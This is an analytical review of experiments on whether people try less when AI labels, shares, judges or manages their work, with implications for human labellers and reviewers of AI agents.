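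The story broke off in the middle. To read the end, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of copying out text. The researchers then drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave the drawn amount and read on. Participants had good reason to state their true limit, because a higher offer never raised the amount drawn.

People who saw the AI label rated the story worse, especially in authenticity and literary merit. Yet they offered 17.8 cents and 2.30 minutes of work for the ending, almost the same as the 18.0 cents and 2.34 minutes the other participants offered. Many participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even they did not bid less for the story labelled as AI-written.

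The 542 people who were willing to work for at least a minute then copied text for one minute. Nothing depended on how many words they typed, so the study treats this as a measure of voluntary effort. Abel and Johnson report that people who had seen the AI label typed 19.4% more words. Their table shows a slightly smaller gap of 3.3 words on a base of 19.2, or about 17%.

That gap depends on a few extreme counts. When Abel and Johnson capped the highest and lowest counts, the gap shrank to 1.7 words, with a margin of error of about 2.5 words either way. So the AI label may not have made people work harder at all. A large drop in effort is still unlikely, because the lower end of that range is a drop of less than one word.

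Nikolova and colleagues object that the two results are hard to compare because only people who had agreed to work reached the typing stage. This probably matters less than it seems, because about 83% of participants reached it and the label hardly changed how much work people would accept. Selection could still distort the result if the label changed which people agreed without changing how many, but there is no sign that it did.

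The task people were given matters more. Those asked for a new slogan were adding to three that an AI system had supposedly written, so they might wonder whether anyone needed another. Others had to copy out a text to read a story, and knowing that ChatGPT wrote the story would give them no reason to think the copying was unnecessary. If people try less when a machine seems to make their contribution unnecessary, they should try less on the slogan but not on the copying, which is roughly what happened. Neither team tested this explanation.

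People may also have read the story less attentively when it was labelled as AI-written. Both groups spent about 160 seconds on it, but when Abel and Johnson asked who had said a certain line, 86% of those who thought Brown had written the story remembered, compared with 80% of those who saw the AI label. An employer who only timed the readers would have missed this difference. However, it is only just larger than chance would usually produce, and memory for one quotation is a weak measure of attention.

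### Second in line behind a robot

When a machine shared the work, people again spent a normal amount of time on it but got poorer results. People sometimes try less in a team than alone because they expect others to cover for them, which psychologists call social loafing. For instance, people clap more quietly in a group and pull less hard on a shared rope. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether working with a robot can have this effect.

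In one experiment, 42 students in Berlin searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. The pictures were blurred, apart from a small square that moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board a student had looked at. Every student first watched a robotic arm that appeared to photograph and inspect some boards. Half then worked alone, believing that the robot was busy with other boards. The others received boards that the robot had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the faults, and had to correct its mistakes.

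The robot made no mistakes in the first 240 pictures, marking all 72 faults. In the last 80, it missed five of the 24 faults, and the researchers counted how many of those five each student found.

Students who worked alone found 4.2 of the five on average, and those who worked after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered around nine tenths of each picture and took about the same time per picture, 19 seconds at the start and 11 near the end. Both also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues think the students who worked after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

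The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The published $p$-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which can only detect a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The formal comparisons of time and area also exclude the last 80 pictures, where the missed faults were, although the averages for those pictures look similar.

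Loafing is only one possible explanation. Another is that people tend to miss things they seldom come across, a problem well known among those who screen luggage or mammograms. Students who worked alone had been finding faults from the start, while those who worked after the robot had gone through 240 pictures without a single unmarked fault to find. They could have tried as hard as ever and still missed one when it appeared. So could someone who reviews the actions of an AI agent that is nearly always right.

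Some simple arithmetic shows what the lapse would cost. If two inspectors each find 70% of faults and work independently, together they find

$$1 - (1 - 0.7)^2 = 91\%.$$

A second inspector adds less if they relax because of the first. In the circuit-board task, the robot missed five of 96 faults. Students who searched as well as those working alone would have cut this to about 0.8 on average, but the students who checked after the robot cut it to only 1.7, about twice as many. The robot and student together still missed far fewer faults than the robot alone, or than a student alone, who missed about a fifth of them.

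### Is a robot worse than a human colleague?

Cymek and colleagues had no group that worked after a human partner, so their experiment can't show whether the robot mattered or whether any reliable partner would have had the same effect. In an earlier experiment that they describe, by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people filled gift bags with cotton balls, both alone and with either a human or a robot partner. Those with a robot tended to report trying less, but people filled as many bags, with as few mistakes, in every case.

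Cymek later replaced the robot with a human partner in a different search task. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants looked for a letter E hidden in images that imitated mammograms. In the second of two experiments, 57 people worked alone, as the first member of a pair, or as the second. Those who came second saw marks that they believed a colleague had made. As with the robot, the marks were perfect for three quarters of the session and then stopped, which left nine targets unmarked.

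The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people who worked alone and 8.9 for first inspectors. They found 3.1 of the nine targets, compared with 3.2 for people who worked alone. Only the difference in time between first and second inspectors was statistically clear. Part of it came from first inspectors taking longer than people who worked alone, perhaps because they knew a colleague would see their marks. In the other experiment, where second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, Cymek found no sign of loafing in either position.

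People slackened behind a robot but not behind a person in these experiments, though the type of partner may not explain the difference. The letter task was much harder, and people who worked alone found only about a third of the targets, so there was less room for a drop. With about 20 people in each group, a moderate drop could also have gone unnoticed. People do sometimes loaf behind a reliable human. Cymek cites a study that she and Dietrich Manzey published in 2022, in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant while attending to two other tasks. Those who checked second, after a partner, checked far less than people who worked alone and missed more defects.

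The number of tasks may therefore matter more than whether the partner is a machine, because someone with other things to do can use the attention she saves by trusting the first check. If so, an overseer who watches several AI agents at once would be more likely to put less effort into checking than one who reads a single record from beginning to end.

### Working in a line with an algorithm

In an economics experiment, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2023) directly compared human and machine partners. *Peer effects in an automated world* concludes that people who work with algorithms do worse than people who work with other people, especially when the team shares its pay. An earlier version, *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (2019), describes the experiment in detail.

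In an experiment with 192 participants, groups of three worked on a virtual assembly line, copying a coloured pattern onto a grid of 49 squares. The first worker filled in the blue squares, the second the yellow and the third the green. Each had 12 seconds before the grid moved on. A correct square earned one cent and a wrong one lost a cent. Half of the participants worked in groups where a computer program, described to them as a robot, took one of the three places. The researchers gave the robot the average person's rate of correct, wrong and empty squares. Participants knew the robot's place in the line.

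Within each half, some participants earned what they produced themselves, and others received a third of what their group produced. In theory, a robot should weaken a different motive under each kind of pay. Under shared pay, kind people work harder because their colleagues earn more too, but nobody works harder to earn money for a robot. Under individual pay, envious people work harder to keep up with the others, but few people envy a robot.

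People who worked with a robot produced 8.3 cents less in each five-minute period, with a margin of error of about 7 cents. This loss was about 2% of the roughly 350 cents a typical worker produced. The loss was 9.6 cents under team pay and 7.5 cents under individual pay, and neither figure was statistically significant on its own. The difference between them is far too small to show that robots reduce output more under team pay.

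Better evidence for that claim comes from workers who were second in line, with either a person or a robot after them. Under team pay, those with a person next produced 35 cents more than those with a robot next, or about a tenth of their output. Under individual pay, the difference was only 5 cents and could easily be chance. Corgnet and colleagues think that people don't want to be seen costing the next person money, and don't feel this with a robot. But the team-pay figure comes from 68 observations. Anyone with a person after them also had the robot before them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who came next.

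The results by personality are mixed. After the task, participants chose between ways of splitting money with someone else, which showed how kind or envious they were. Consistent with the theory, envious people under individual pay produced 18.6 cents less when a robot was in the group, while the others' output did not change. Under team pay, kind people produced 15.8 cents less with a robot and the others 6.0 cents less, but these estimates are too imprecise to say that the two groups differed.

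Corgnet and colleagues suggest that people tried less because they lost the push that comes from working with others, and that they were indifferent to the robot itself. People in both kinds of group gave similar answers about how pleasant and stressful the work felt and how much in control they were, so dislike of robots doesn't seem to be the reason.

Many annotators never had this motivation, because they work alone at home and their labels go into a database instead of to a colleague whose earnings depend on them. If Corgnet and colleagues are right, replacing the next person in line with software would reduce effort most in teams whose members know each other's work and share the reward, such as a small group of red-teamers. It would change little for someone who picks up single tasks from a platform.

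The robot in this experiment only took its turn and did not evaluate anyone. The effects may be harder to offset when an AI system evaluates the worker, since Abel found that even paying for performance did not offset them.

### Groups that use a chatbot

In *Generative AI as a Teammate* (Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, 2026), 28 people in seven groups of four came up with ideas and evaluated them in an online chat, with help from a chatbot. The researchers found no general increase in social loafing. Some participants left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas.

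Seven groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the 28 participants provide less information than 28 people working separately would, because members of a group influence one another. Each participant also still had three human colleagues who could see what they wrote. According to Corgnet and colleagues' account, people should slacken least in that situation. The study therefore can't show how an annotator would behave when correcting a chatbot's drafts without human colleagues.

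## Do people try less when a machine judges their work?

In the two experiments that most directly tested the effect of AI judges, some people spent less time on their work, or wrote worse text for its length, when they knew that an AI system would judge it. The drop was clearest among people who cared little about the cause they were helping. An experiment with online workers who had to take a task seriously found no drop.

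AI judges are cheap, which gives employers a strong reason to use them. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, needed grades for 4,160 image captions. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each on the grading and cost $6,480 in total. ChatGPT did it for $11.67, plus a day of a researcher's time to write and run the program. Nobody appears to have published figures on how much human feedback on AI is already judged by models. But AI judges already apply experts' rubrics to chatbots' answers, and a developer could use the same method on a labeller's caption or written critique.

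### Fundraising messages for a food bank

In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 2,280 Americans in a paid online survey whether they would also spend a few minutes helping a good cause. The 1,491 who agreed then learned they would write a message encouraging people to donate to a local food bank.

Some volunteers learned that a group of people would rate how effective their message was, and others that an AI algorithm would. With either kind of judge, some volunteers could also earn one cent for each point their message scored out of 100, plus $10 if it was among the 20 best. The software timed the volunteers' writing without their knowledge. Nobody had told them how long to take, so Abel and colleagues treat extra time as a sign of effort.

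Among volunteers who could earn money, those with human judges wrote for about 336 seconds, and those with an AI judge wrote for 23 seconds less. This gap was not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.09, or 0.07 after adjustment for differences such as age and education). Without pay, the gap was 7 seconds and could easily be chance.

Spending 23 fewer seconds writing would also do little harm to the messages. A separate group of 1,000 people scored them from 0 to 100, and an extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with only about 2 more points, so 23 seconds would correspond to about a third of a point. The average score was about 2 points lower with the AI judge without pay and less than 1 point lower with pay, but both drops could be due to chance.

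People may hold back because they expect an AI judge to reward facts and figures over feeling. Abel and colleagues tested this by telling another unpaid group, truthfully, that the AI would assess how "sympathetic, emotionally impactful, and relatable" each message was. The volunteers believed it, and the share who expected emotional language to score well was about 20 percentage points higher than among those with the ordinary AI judge. But they did not think the judge was any fairer or better at its job, and they wrote for 16 seconds less, though that difference could be due to chance. The ordinary AI judge had almost no effect on how long unpaid volunteers wrote, so the 7-second gap comes entirely from the group with the supposedly human-like judge.

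Experience with AI didn't help much either. Compared with less frequent users, people who used AI several times a week thought the AI judge was more effective, but they showed no sign of trying harder for it. Familiarity alone may not make AI feedback workers comfortable with an AI judge, even though they use such systems all day.

### Volunteers who cared less about the cause

The results differed between volunteers with high and low mission alignment, which the averages don't show. Before the task, Abel and colleagues asked volunteers to rate from 0 to 100 how much the government should prioritise food shortages over other social problems, then split them at the median answer of 80. People above the median also donated 27% more of their bonus to the food bank, and adjusting for political views did not change the results, which suggests that the question measured more than politics.

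The table shows how many more or fewer seconds people spent writing with an AI judge than with human judges. The ± figures are approximate 95% margins of error, and the unpaid column combines the ordinary and human-like AI judges.

| | Without pay | With pay |
|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | −7 ± 22 | −23 ± 26 |
| Cared less about the cause | −36 ± 31 | −36 ± 36 |
| Cared more about the cause | +21 ± 31 | −10 ± 35 |

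Volunteers who cared less wrote for 36 seconds less when a machine judged their work, whether or not they were paid. With pay, the drop was 40 seconds after adjusting for their backgrounds. Abel and colleagues put these drops at 12% to 14%. Volunteers who cared more showed no detectable effect, with or without pay.

Pay raised effort but did not close the gap between human and AI judges. Among less committed people, it added about 29 seconds whether the judge was human or AI. An employer who switched to AI judges and began paying for quality would therefore get roughly as much effort as unpaid volunteers gave human judges, and less than if the employer had paid for quality and kept human judges.

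After writing the message, volunteers could choose to add hashtags for the campaign. Unpaid volunteers who cared less about the cause also spent 9.7 seconds (16%) less on this with an AI judge. Adding hashtags was discretionary effort, like the extra slogan in the experiment by Nikolova and colleagues.

The evidence that commitment protects people from the effect comes mainly from unpaid volunteers, among whom the AI judge's effect on the two groups differed by 57 seconds, well beyond chance. Abel and colleagues write that the difference was also significant with pay. But the published test compares paid volunteers who had an AI judge with unpaid volunteers who had human judges, so it mixes the effect of the judge with that of the money. When the volunteers with AI judges and those with human judges are all paid, the difference is about 26 seconds. A rough calculation suggests that chance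 would produce a difference that large about one time in three.

Committed volunteers wrote for about 46 seconds longer than the others when an AI judged their work, but no longer than the others when the judges were human and there was no pay. This may be because people who care little about a food bank still care what other people think of their writing, and lose that motive when only a machine will read it.

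If the same is true of AI feedback, an AI judge would reduce the effort of someone like a red-teamer who took the job because she worries about dangerous AI less than that of an annotator who picks tasks by their hourly rate. But even the less committed people in this experiment had volunteered for a good cause, and the one-third of survey participants who refused never wrote a message. A paid workforce probably includes many people like those who refused, and the experiment can't show how they would react to an AI judge.

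### After good and bad results

About a week later, Abel and colleagues told the volunteers whether their message had scored above or below the median. The 1,331 who took part in this second survey could then write an unpaid campaign slogan. Overall, the kind of judge barely affected how long they spent on it.

Abel and colleagues emphasise the people who got bad news. Among unpaid volunteers told that their message had scored below the median, those with an AI judge spent 12.6 seconds (about 20%) less on the slogan. They call this difference significant, but their table does not support that, because the margin of error is about 15 seconds either way and the true effect could be zero.

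The table better supports a different result, which is that the AI judge's effect on writing time depended on the score. The effect was 22 seconds more favourable after a good score than after a bad one, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Part of that difference comes from people with good scores, who wrote for about 10 seconds longer if an AI had judged them. So there is some sign that people react more strongly to an AI judge's verdict, whether good or bad, but little evidence that criticism from an AI is especially discouraging.

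This is hard to reconcile with Margalit and Raviv's *When Your Boss is an Algorithm* (2024), in which, according to Abel and colleagues, positive feedback motivated people less when it came from AI managers than when it came from human managers. The results may differ because the studies gave people different kinds of good news. *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023), an anonymous plan for what appears to be Margalit and Raviv's experiment, describes a manager who assigns tasks and does not judge the finished work. Some workers would hear that an algorithm had chosen their task, and others that a member of the human resources team had. The good news would be getting the better-paid task they had wanted.

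The task resembled data labelling. Workers on Mechanical Turk would read eight comments about the future of fashion and rate the tone of each from −100 to +100. Three of the comments were in effect planted test items. Two were neutral, and one had the opposite tone to the rest. The plan predicted that workers would try harder after a good experience with a human manager than after a good one with an algorithm, and that they would try less hard after a bad experience with an algorithm than after a bad one with a human. Abel and colleagues report results that support only the first prediction.

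### Longer captions and more pasting

Almog and colleagues used a task closer to ordinary labelling, since companies pay people to caption images for training data. They recruited 208 Americans online to describe 20 everyday photographs, such as one of a vendor squeezing oranges, in 150 to 400 characters each. About half knew that ChatGPT would score their captions for interest, effort and accuracy, while the rest knew that a graduate would.

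Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. People competed only with others who had the same kind of judge, so nobody had a reason to try less because they expected ChatGPT to be strict or easily pleased.

Whichever judge people had expected, both ChatGPT and the graduate students then graded every caption.

| | Expected a human judge | Expected an AI judge |
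|---|---|---|
| Characters per caption | 229 | 251 |
| Seconds per caption | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from graduate students (0 to 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (0 to 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |

Quantity here means length, since everyone wrote 20 captions. People with an AI judge wrote about 10% more, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations.

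Almog and colleagues conclude that quality fell, but the graduate students' grades were lower only after an adjustment for length. The students gave about one point more for every 100 extra characters. Captions for the AI judge were 22 characters longer, so at that rate they should have scored 0.22 points higher, but they scored only 0.10 points higher, a shortfall of 0.12. By the same calculation, the shortfall in ChatGPT's grades was about 0.38 points. Depending on who graded and how, captions of equal length were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse when people expected an AI judge.

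Whether to adjust the grades for length depends on what the employer wants. People chose how much to write, and a longer caption can reflect more effort. An employer who pays for captions, whatever their length, would care more about the unadjusted grades. On those, the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for an AI judge, while ChatGPT preferred the ones written for a person. People wrote more for the AI judge, and the extra words improved the captions less than extra words usually did, but it would be wrong to conclude simply that the AI judge made the work worse.

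The differences in the table are also less certain than their published $p$-values suggest. The tests behind them appear to treat the 4,160 captions as independent, but each person wrote 20 captions and people have consistent habits. The adjusted comparison of quality accounts for this and is still significant.

Almog and colleagues could not see what people did outside the experiment's web page, so they treated pasted text as a sign that someone had used an outside tool such as a chatbot. People pasted about twice as often when they expected an AI judge as when they expected a human one. But roughly three quarters of all the pasted captions came from 26 people, who each pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. If chance had put a few more of them in the group with a human judge, the gap would have been much smaller.

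Outside tools don't explain the lower quality. The human graders gave pasted captions higher grades, so more pasting should have raised the average. When Almog and colleagues looked only at captions without pasted text, ChatGPT still gave lower grades to those written for an AI judge, though the human graders saw no clear difference.

For a developer who wants human judgement, labellers pasting from chatbots may matter more than the small loss of quality. If an AI judge makes labellers feel freer to give their work to a chatbot, the developer could save money on grading but get less of the human feedback it was paying for.

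### Less time or more words?

People in both experiments spent less time on each piece of work when an AI judged it, although one experiment found that they did less and the other that they wrote more. The caption writers took about 9 seconds (10%) less per caption. This gap disappeared when Almog and colleagues compared pasted and unpasted captions separately, so people who did their own writing took about as long for either judge. Some of the food bank volunteers may have saved time in the same way, by asking a chatbot for a draft.

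Labellers paid by the piece are more like the caption writers than the volunteers, because they do many similar items for money, whereas the volunteers each wrote a single message for charity. The caption experiment is therefore the better guide to how labellers might handle written work. They might write at length but polish less, and perhaps paste in text.

Yet neither experiment paid by the piece in the usual sense. Caption writers who hurried could not write more than twenty captions, whereas a labeller paid a fixed rate per item can use the time she saves to label more. If she spent 7% less time on each item, as the paid volunteers did with an AI judge, she would finish about 7% more items in an hour and earn about 7% more. Her employer could easily mistake the higher output for extra effort.

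Preference comparisons also differ, because a worker who only picks the better of two answers can't put in more effort by writing more. She can reduce her effort only by thinking for less time or asking a chatbot to choose. Neither experiment measured how well people make such choices.

### When the judge is a fixed rule

A simple program can score planted test items by comparing each answer with the known one, so an employer doesn't need a chatbot for this. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, tested a judge of this kind on 504 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers took a 100-question personality test, which lasted about 15 minutes, and would get a $1.30 bonus if the judge decided they had taken it seriously. Some knew the judge was a researcher, and others knew it was an algorithm.

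The algorithm and the researcher used the same signs of carelessness, such as disagreeing with the statement "I can count from one to twenty-five". By those criteria, 63.9% of workers judged by the algorithm took the test seriously, compared with 64.3% of those judged by the researcher. The two groups also reported equal effort and enjoyment. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the algorithm could have caused a modest drop, but a large one is unlikely.

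This is the evidence closest to a check on a labeller's care, and it suggests that people who know they are being checked respond more to the check itself than to whether a human or a machine does it. One limitation is that over a third of workers failed the seriousness test under either judge, and anyone who was never going to read the questions couldn't become less careful because an algorithm was judging them.

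Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, got a different result with 254 other workers from the same site. Each worker had 120 points, worth a cent each, and could give some up, which stood in for effort. Each point given up earned a manager two. In one version, the manager saw how many points the worker had given up before deciding how many were enough for a bonus. In the other, the manager set the threshold in advance and a program applied it. Workers gave up about 11 fewer points in the automated version.

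A score on planted test items works like the automated version, since nobody looks at the work and decides to be generous. But Strobel's workers gave up money instead of doing a task, and each chose an amount for both versions. Comparing the two may have made the difference seem more important to them than it would to a labeller who only works under one system.

In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) gave workers a real but dull task, moving sliders to their exact midpoints on a screen. Either a human manager or an algorithm decided whether a worker had to reach a minimum number of sliders to be paid. Workers did better when a human manager imposed the minimum, but they were then less likely to trust that manager with any money. When the algorithm imposed it, they did neither better nor worse. Similarly, the robots in the assembly-line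 experiment by Corgnet and colleagues didn't motivate people the way humans did.

### What an AI judge can tell people

The AI judges described so far gave people little more than a score or a bonus, but an AI judge can also tell people what they did wrong. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studied this at a large financial services company, where 265 employees received feedback on their work from either an AI system or human managers. The company chose at random which of the two to name as the source, so some employees thought a manager had written the AI system's feedback, and others thought the AI system had written a manager's.

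Employees who received the AI system's feedback performed 12.9% better than those who received a manager's. The system found more mistakes than managers did and suggested more ways to correct each one. But employees who believed their feedback came from AI performed 5.4% worse than those who believed it came from a manager. This effect was smaller for employees who had been at the company longer.

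A labeller who gets a useful explanation from an AI judge might therefore do better work even though she knows it came from an AI. If the judge gives her only a score, or no feedback at all, she would still be discouraged but would have no advice to help her improve. Many labellers also move from project to project, so they may lack the long ties to an employer that seem to have reduced the effect.

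AI judges can also change how people react to lower pay. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 Minecraft players spent three rounds trying to make an iron pickaxe, and a manager rated their skill and set their pay after each round. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed rules written by people paid 18 cents, yet players reported no detectable loss of motivation. Motivation did fall under a harsher AI manager that paid 11 cents.

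The two AI managers may not differ as much as this suggests. The estimated loss of motivation was 0.07 for the milder one and 0.14 for the harsher one, but the margins of error overlap widely. Players also reported their own motivation, which may not match how hard they worked. The results on fairness are clearer. Players with a human manager felt they were treated much less fairly when their rating was lower than they thought they deserved, and this mattered less with the milder AI manager. If labellers react the same way, fewer may protest when an AI judge wrongly rejects their work, and their employer may take longer to discover the judge's mistakes.

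## Is it lost meaning that lowers effort, or something else?

Lost meaning explains some of the drops in effort better than others. It fits the cell-labelling experiment, where people did more work when they knew what it was for. It fits the AI judge case less well, because the volunteers who cared most about the food bank did not withhold effort. It also doesn't explain why people who check things for a long time miss faults even when they know the work matters.

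### A simple model of effort

A small model helps to keep the explanations apart. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose a worker chooses how much effort $e$ to put into her work, and picks the amount that makes this as large as possible:

$$(\pi b + \lambda v + r)\,e - \frac{c e^2}{2}$$

Here $\pi$ is the chance that someone notices her care and pays for it, and $b$ is the bonus she would get. $\lambda$ is the chance that her contribution changes anything, and $v$ is how much she cares about that change. $r$ is recognition, and $c$ is how burdensome she finds effort. The burden rises with the square of effort because each extra bit of concentration is harder than the last.

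One more unit of effort is worth $\pi b + \lambda v + r$ to her and costs her $ce$. She stops where the two are equal:

$$e^* = \frac{\pi b + \lambda v + r}{c}$$

If $\pi b = 2$, $\lambda v = 3$, $r = 1$ and $c = 1$, her effort is 6. If she then learns that the developer discards her labels, $\lambda$ drops to zero and her effort falls to 3. She keeps working because careful work still earns her money and recognition. The warning in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment probably lowered $\pi$ as well as $\lambda$, since nobody would check labels that weren't saved.

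Each doubt changes a different part of the formula:

| Doubt | Change in the model | Effort falls from 6 to | The loss is larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer discards the work | $\lambda$ falls to 0 | 3 | people who care more |
| A machine might do it anyway | $\lambda$ halves | 4.5 | people who care more |
| Nobody notices the work | $r$ falls to 0 | 5 | nobody in particular |
| The worker stops caring about the purpose | $v$ falls to 0 | 3 | people whose work has more effect |
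| The judge often misses good work | $\pi$ halves | 5 | people with more money at stake |

A worker's effort might be 3 because the developer discards the work, because she no longer cares about it, or because she is tired and $c$ has doubled. An experimenter can't tell these apart by measuring effort alone, and also has to vary the bonus, the cause or the working conditions and see which workers change their effort.

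### What the model borrows from research on groups

The product $\lambda v$ comes from psychological theories of motivation. In expectancy-value theories, people try hard if they expect effort to produce good work, expect good work to bring about a result, and want that result. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams applied this idea to teams in their Collective Effort Model. Under this model, according to *Steve Karau* (2020), an article from his university, SIU, people work hard on a group task only if they believe their efforts affect what the group achieves.

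Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, ran three experiments on this and called the resulting losses of motivation "free-rider effects". A labeller can be in the same position. Suppose five people label each item and the majority decides. Her label matters only if the other four split evenly. If each of them is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of that is

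$$6 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2 \approx 15\%.$$

If they are right 90% of the time, it is about 5%. The better her colleagues are, the less her own care changes.

Some psychologists object that people also work for a group because they feel they belong to it. Gockel, Kerr and colleagues (2008), in *Indispensability and group identification as sources of task motivation*, contrast this view with theories that multiply effect by value. The model above leaves out belonging, which may matter little for someone who labels alone but a lot for a close team of red-teamers.

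Communication may matter too. In *Effort And Performance*, people who shared a result but could not talk to each other tried less than people who worked alone. Groups whose members could talk did better than both. But talking also let them pool what they knew, so their better results don't prove that they tried harder.

### Is an AI judge just a noisy grader?

Abel and colleagues think that volunteers put in less effort partly because they expected the AI judge to miss good writing. In the model, that expectation is a lower $\pi$. The difference in effort between volunteers with human judges and those with AI judges should then grow when more money depends on the score.

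The evidence for this is weak. Among all volunteers, the gap was about 15 seconds wider with pay, but by a rough calculation the margin of error on that change is about 33 seconds either way. Among the less committed volunteers, who accounted for the drop, pay hardly changed the gap.

This doesn't rule out the noisy grader, because the experiment was very unlikely to detect its effect. Pay raised writing time by 42 seconds when the judges were human. Paid volunteers rated the human judges' ability to spot effective messages at about 8.0 out of 10 and the AI judge's at about 6.9, or 13% lower. If the effect of pay were also 13% smaller with the AI judge, the gap in writing time between the human-judge and AI-judge groups would widen by only about 6 seconds. A better test would offer a much larger bonus, or tell volunteers how often the judge had been right before and vary that figure.

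Abel and colleagues also adjusted the drop for how effective volunteers thought their judge was. Among less committed, unpaid volunteers, it shrank from 41 seconds to 31, so perceived effectiveness accounted for about a quarter of it. The share was also about a quarter among volunteers who could earn a bonus based on the score, which suggests that they were not simply responding to a smaller chance of earning it. Volunteers may value approval less from a judge who can't tell good writing from bad, which would be a loss of recognition.

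The figure of a quarter is rough. It could be too high, because volunteers formed their own opinions of the judge, and an enthusiastic person might both write for longer and rate the judge more kindly. The true share could also be larger, because a single rating captures a belief imperfectly. The other three quarters are not evidence of lost meaning, since Abel and colleagues asked whether the judging was fair, effective and transparent, which doesn't measure how meaningful the task felt.

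A poor judge could also lower $\lambda$. The food bank's campaign was to draw on the 20 highest-rated messages, so a volunteer might fear that a careless judge would pass over a good one. If this fear lowered effort, the people who cared most about the food bank should have cut their effort most, but they showed no detectable cut.

Lost recognition fits better, though the model predicts that it should reduce everyone's effort by the same amount. The model may be wrong to add motives together. Suppose someone would write for five minutes to help the food bank, and for five minutes to impress a reader. With both motives, she may still write for five minutes, not ten. She would then write for just as long if a machine replaced the reader, while someone who only wanted to impress the reader would have little reason left to write. This would also explain why commitment made no difference to how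 long unpaid volunteers wrote for human judges. This explanation is a guess that fits known results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment that removes the cause and the reader separately.

### Why did effort fall more than reported meaning?

In the slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues, the AI label lowered the reported meaning of the task by 0.07 standard deviations and the number of people who offered a slogan by 13%. These effects look different mostly because they are expressed in different units. The 13% is a drop of 3.4 people in every 100. If willingness to write a slogan follows a bell curve, lowering everyone's willingness by a tenth of a standard deviation would cause that drop, because people who were only just willing would no longer offer one. The two effects are therefore similar in size, and their margins of error overlap.

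Still, lost meaning did not correspond closely to lost effort. Nearly all the evidence of lost effort comes from the Netherlands, but the estimated loss of meaning was no larger there than elsewhere, though the estimates for each country are imprecise.

Participants also rated how meaningful it was to evaluate slogans before they had a chance to write one, so the ratings may not have captured the doubt that affected their effort. A person can think it worthwhile to judge three slogans from a machine and still see no need to write a fourth. In the model, $\lambda$ would then fall for writing but not for judging. Nikolova and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show whether people worried about being replaced, felt less ownership of the task or reacted for some other reason. An experimenter could find out more by telling some participants that the campaign was short of ideas and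 asking everyone how much difference another slogan would make.

### Fading attention and fatigue

The explanations so far are about how hard people choose to try, but someone who wants to do well can also lose concentration. Researchers call the decline in performance during long periods of monitoring the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on it to Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, in which people watching or listening for occasional signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. A phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

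According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline usually occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. A normal shift of reading agent runs lasts much longer than that.

People can find fewer faults for quite different reasons. One measure of how well someone tells faulty items from sound ones is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

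where $H$ is the share of faults she reports, $F$ is the share of sound items she wrongly reports, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose a reviewer reports 80% of faults and 10% of sound items, so that $d'$ is 2.1. An hour later she reports 60% and 3%. She misses twice as many faults, but $d'$ is still 2.1. She can tell the items apart as well as before and has only become more reluctant to report a fault. If she had instead stopped looking at half the items and passed them all, she would report 40% and 5%, and $d'$ would fall to 1.4.

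An employer who plants only faulty test items would see workers catch fewer of them whether the workers had become less perceptive or more reluctant to flag faults, and could not tell which had happened. Planting sound items too would help only partly because, as Klein and Feltmate point out, someone who stops looking can seem to have changed in both ways. Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about how much of the decline comes from each.

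Motivation accounts for part of the decline. In the two studies in *Inattention over time-on-task*, people did worse over time and turned more to other media, but both changes were smaller among those who had received motivating instructions. Monetary rewards have had mixed results. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, had earlier found that continuous rewards and penalties improved overall performance without slowing the decline. That could mean that people use up some mental resource, or that they lose motivation because there is less left to win as the task goes on. Consistent with the second explanation, they found that looking forward to a reward can lessen the decline. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains the decline.

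Fading attention and lost meaning overlap, but their timing should differ. An experimenter could tell half the reviewers that the developer will use their work and the other half that it won't, then give half of each group a break after 30 minutes. Lost meaning should lower performance in the first five minutes, and the drop should persist after the break. If attention is fading, performance should fall later and improve after the break.

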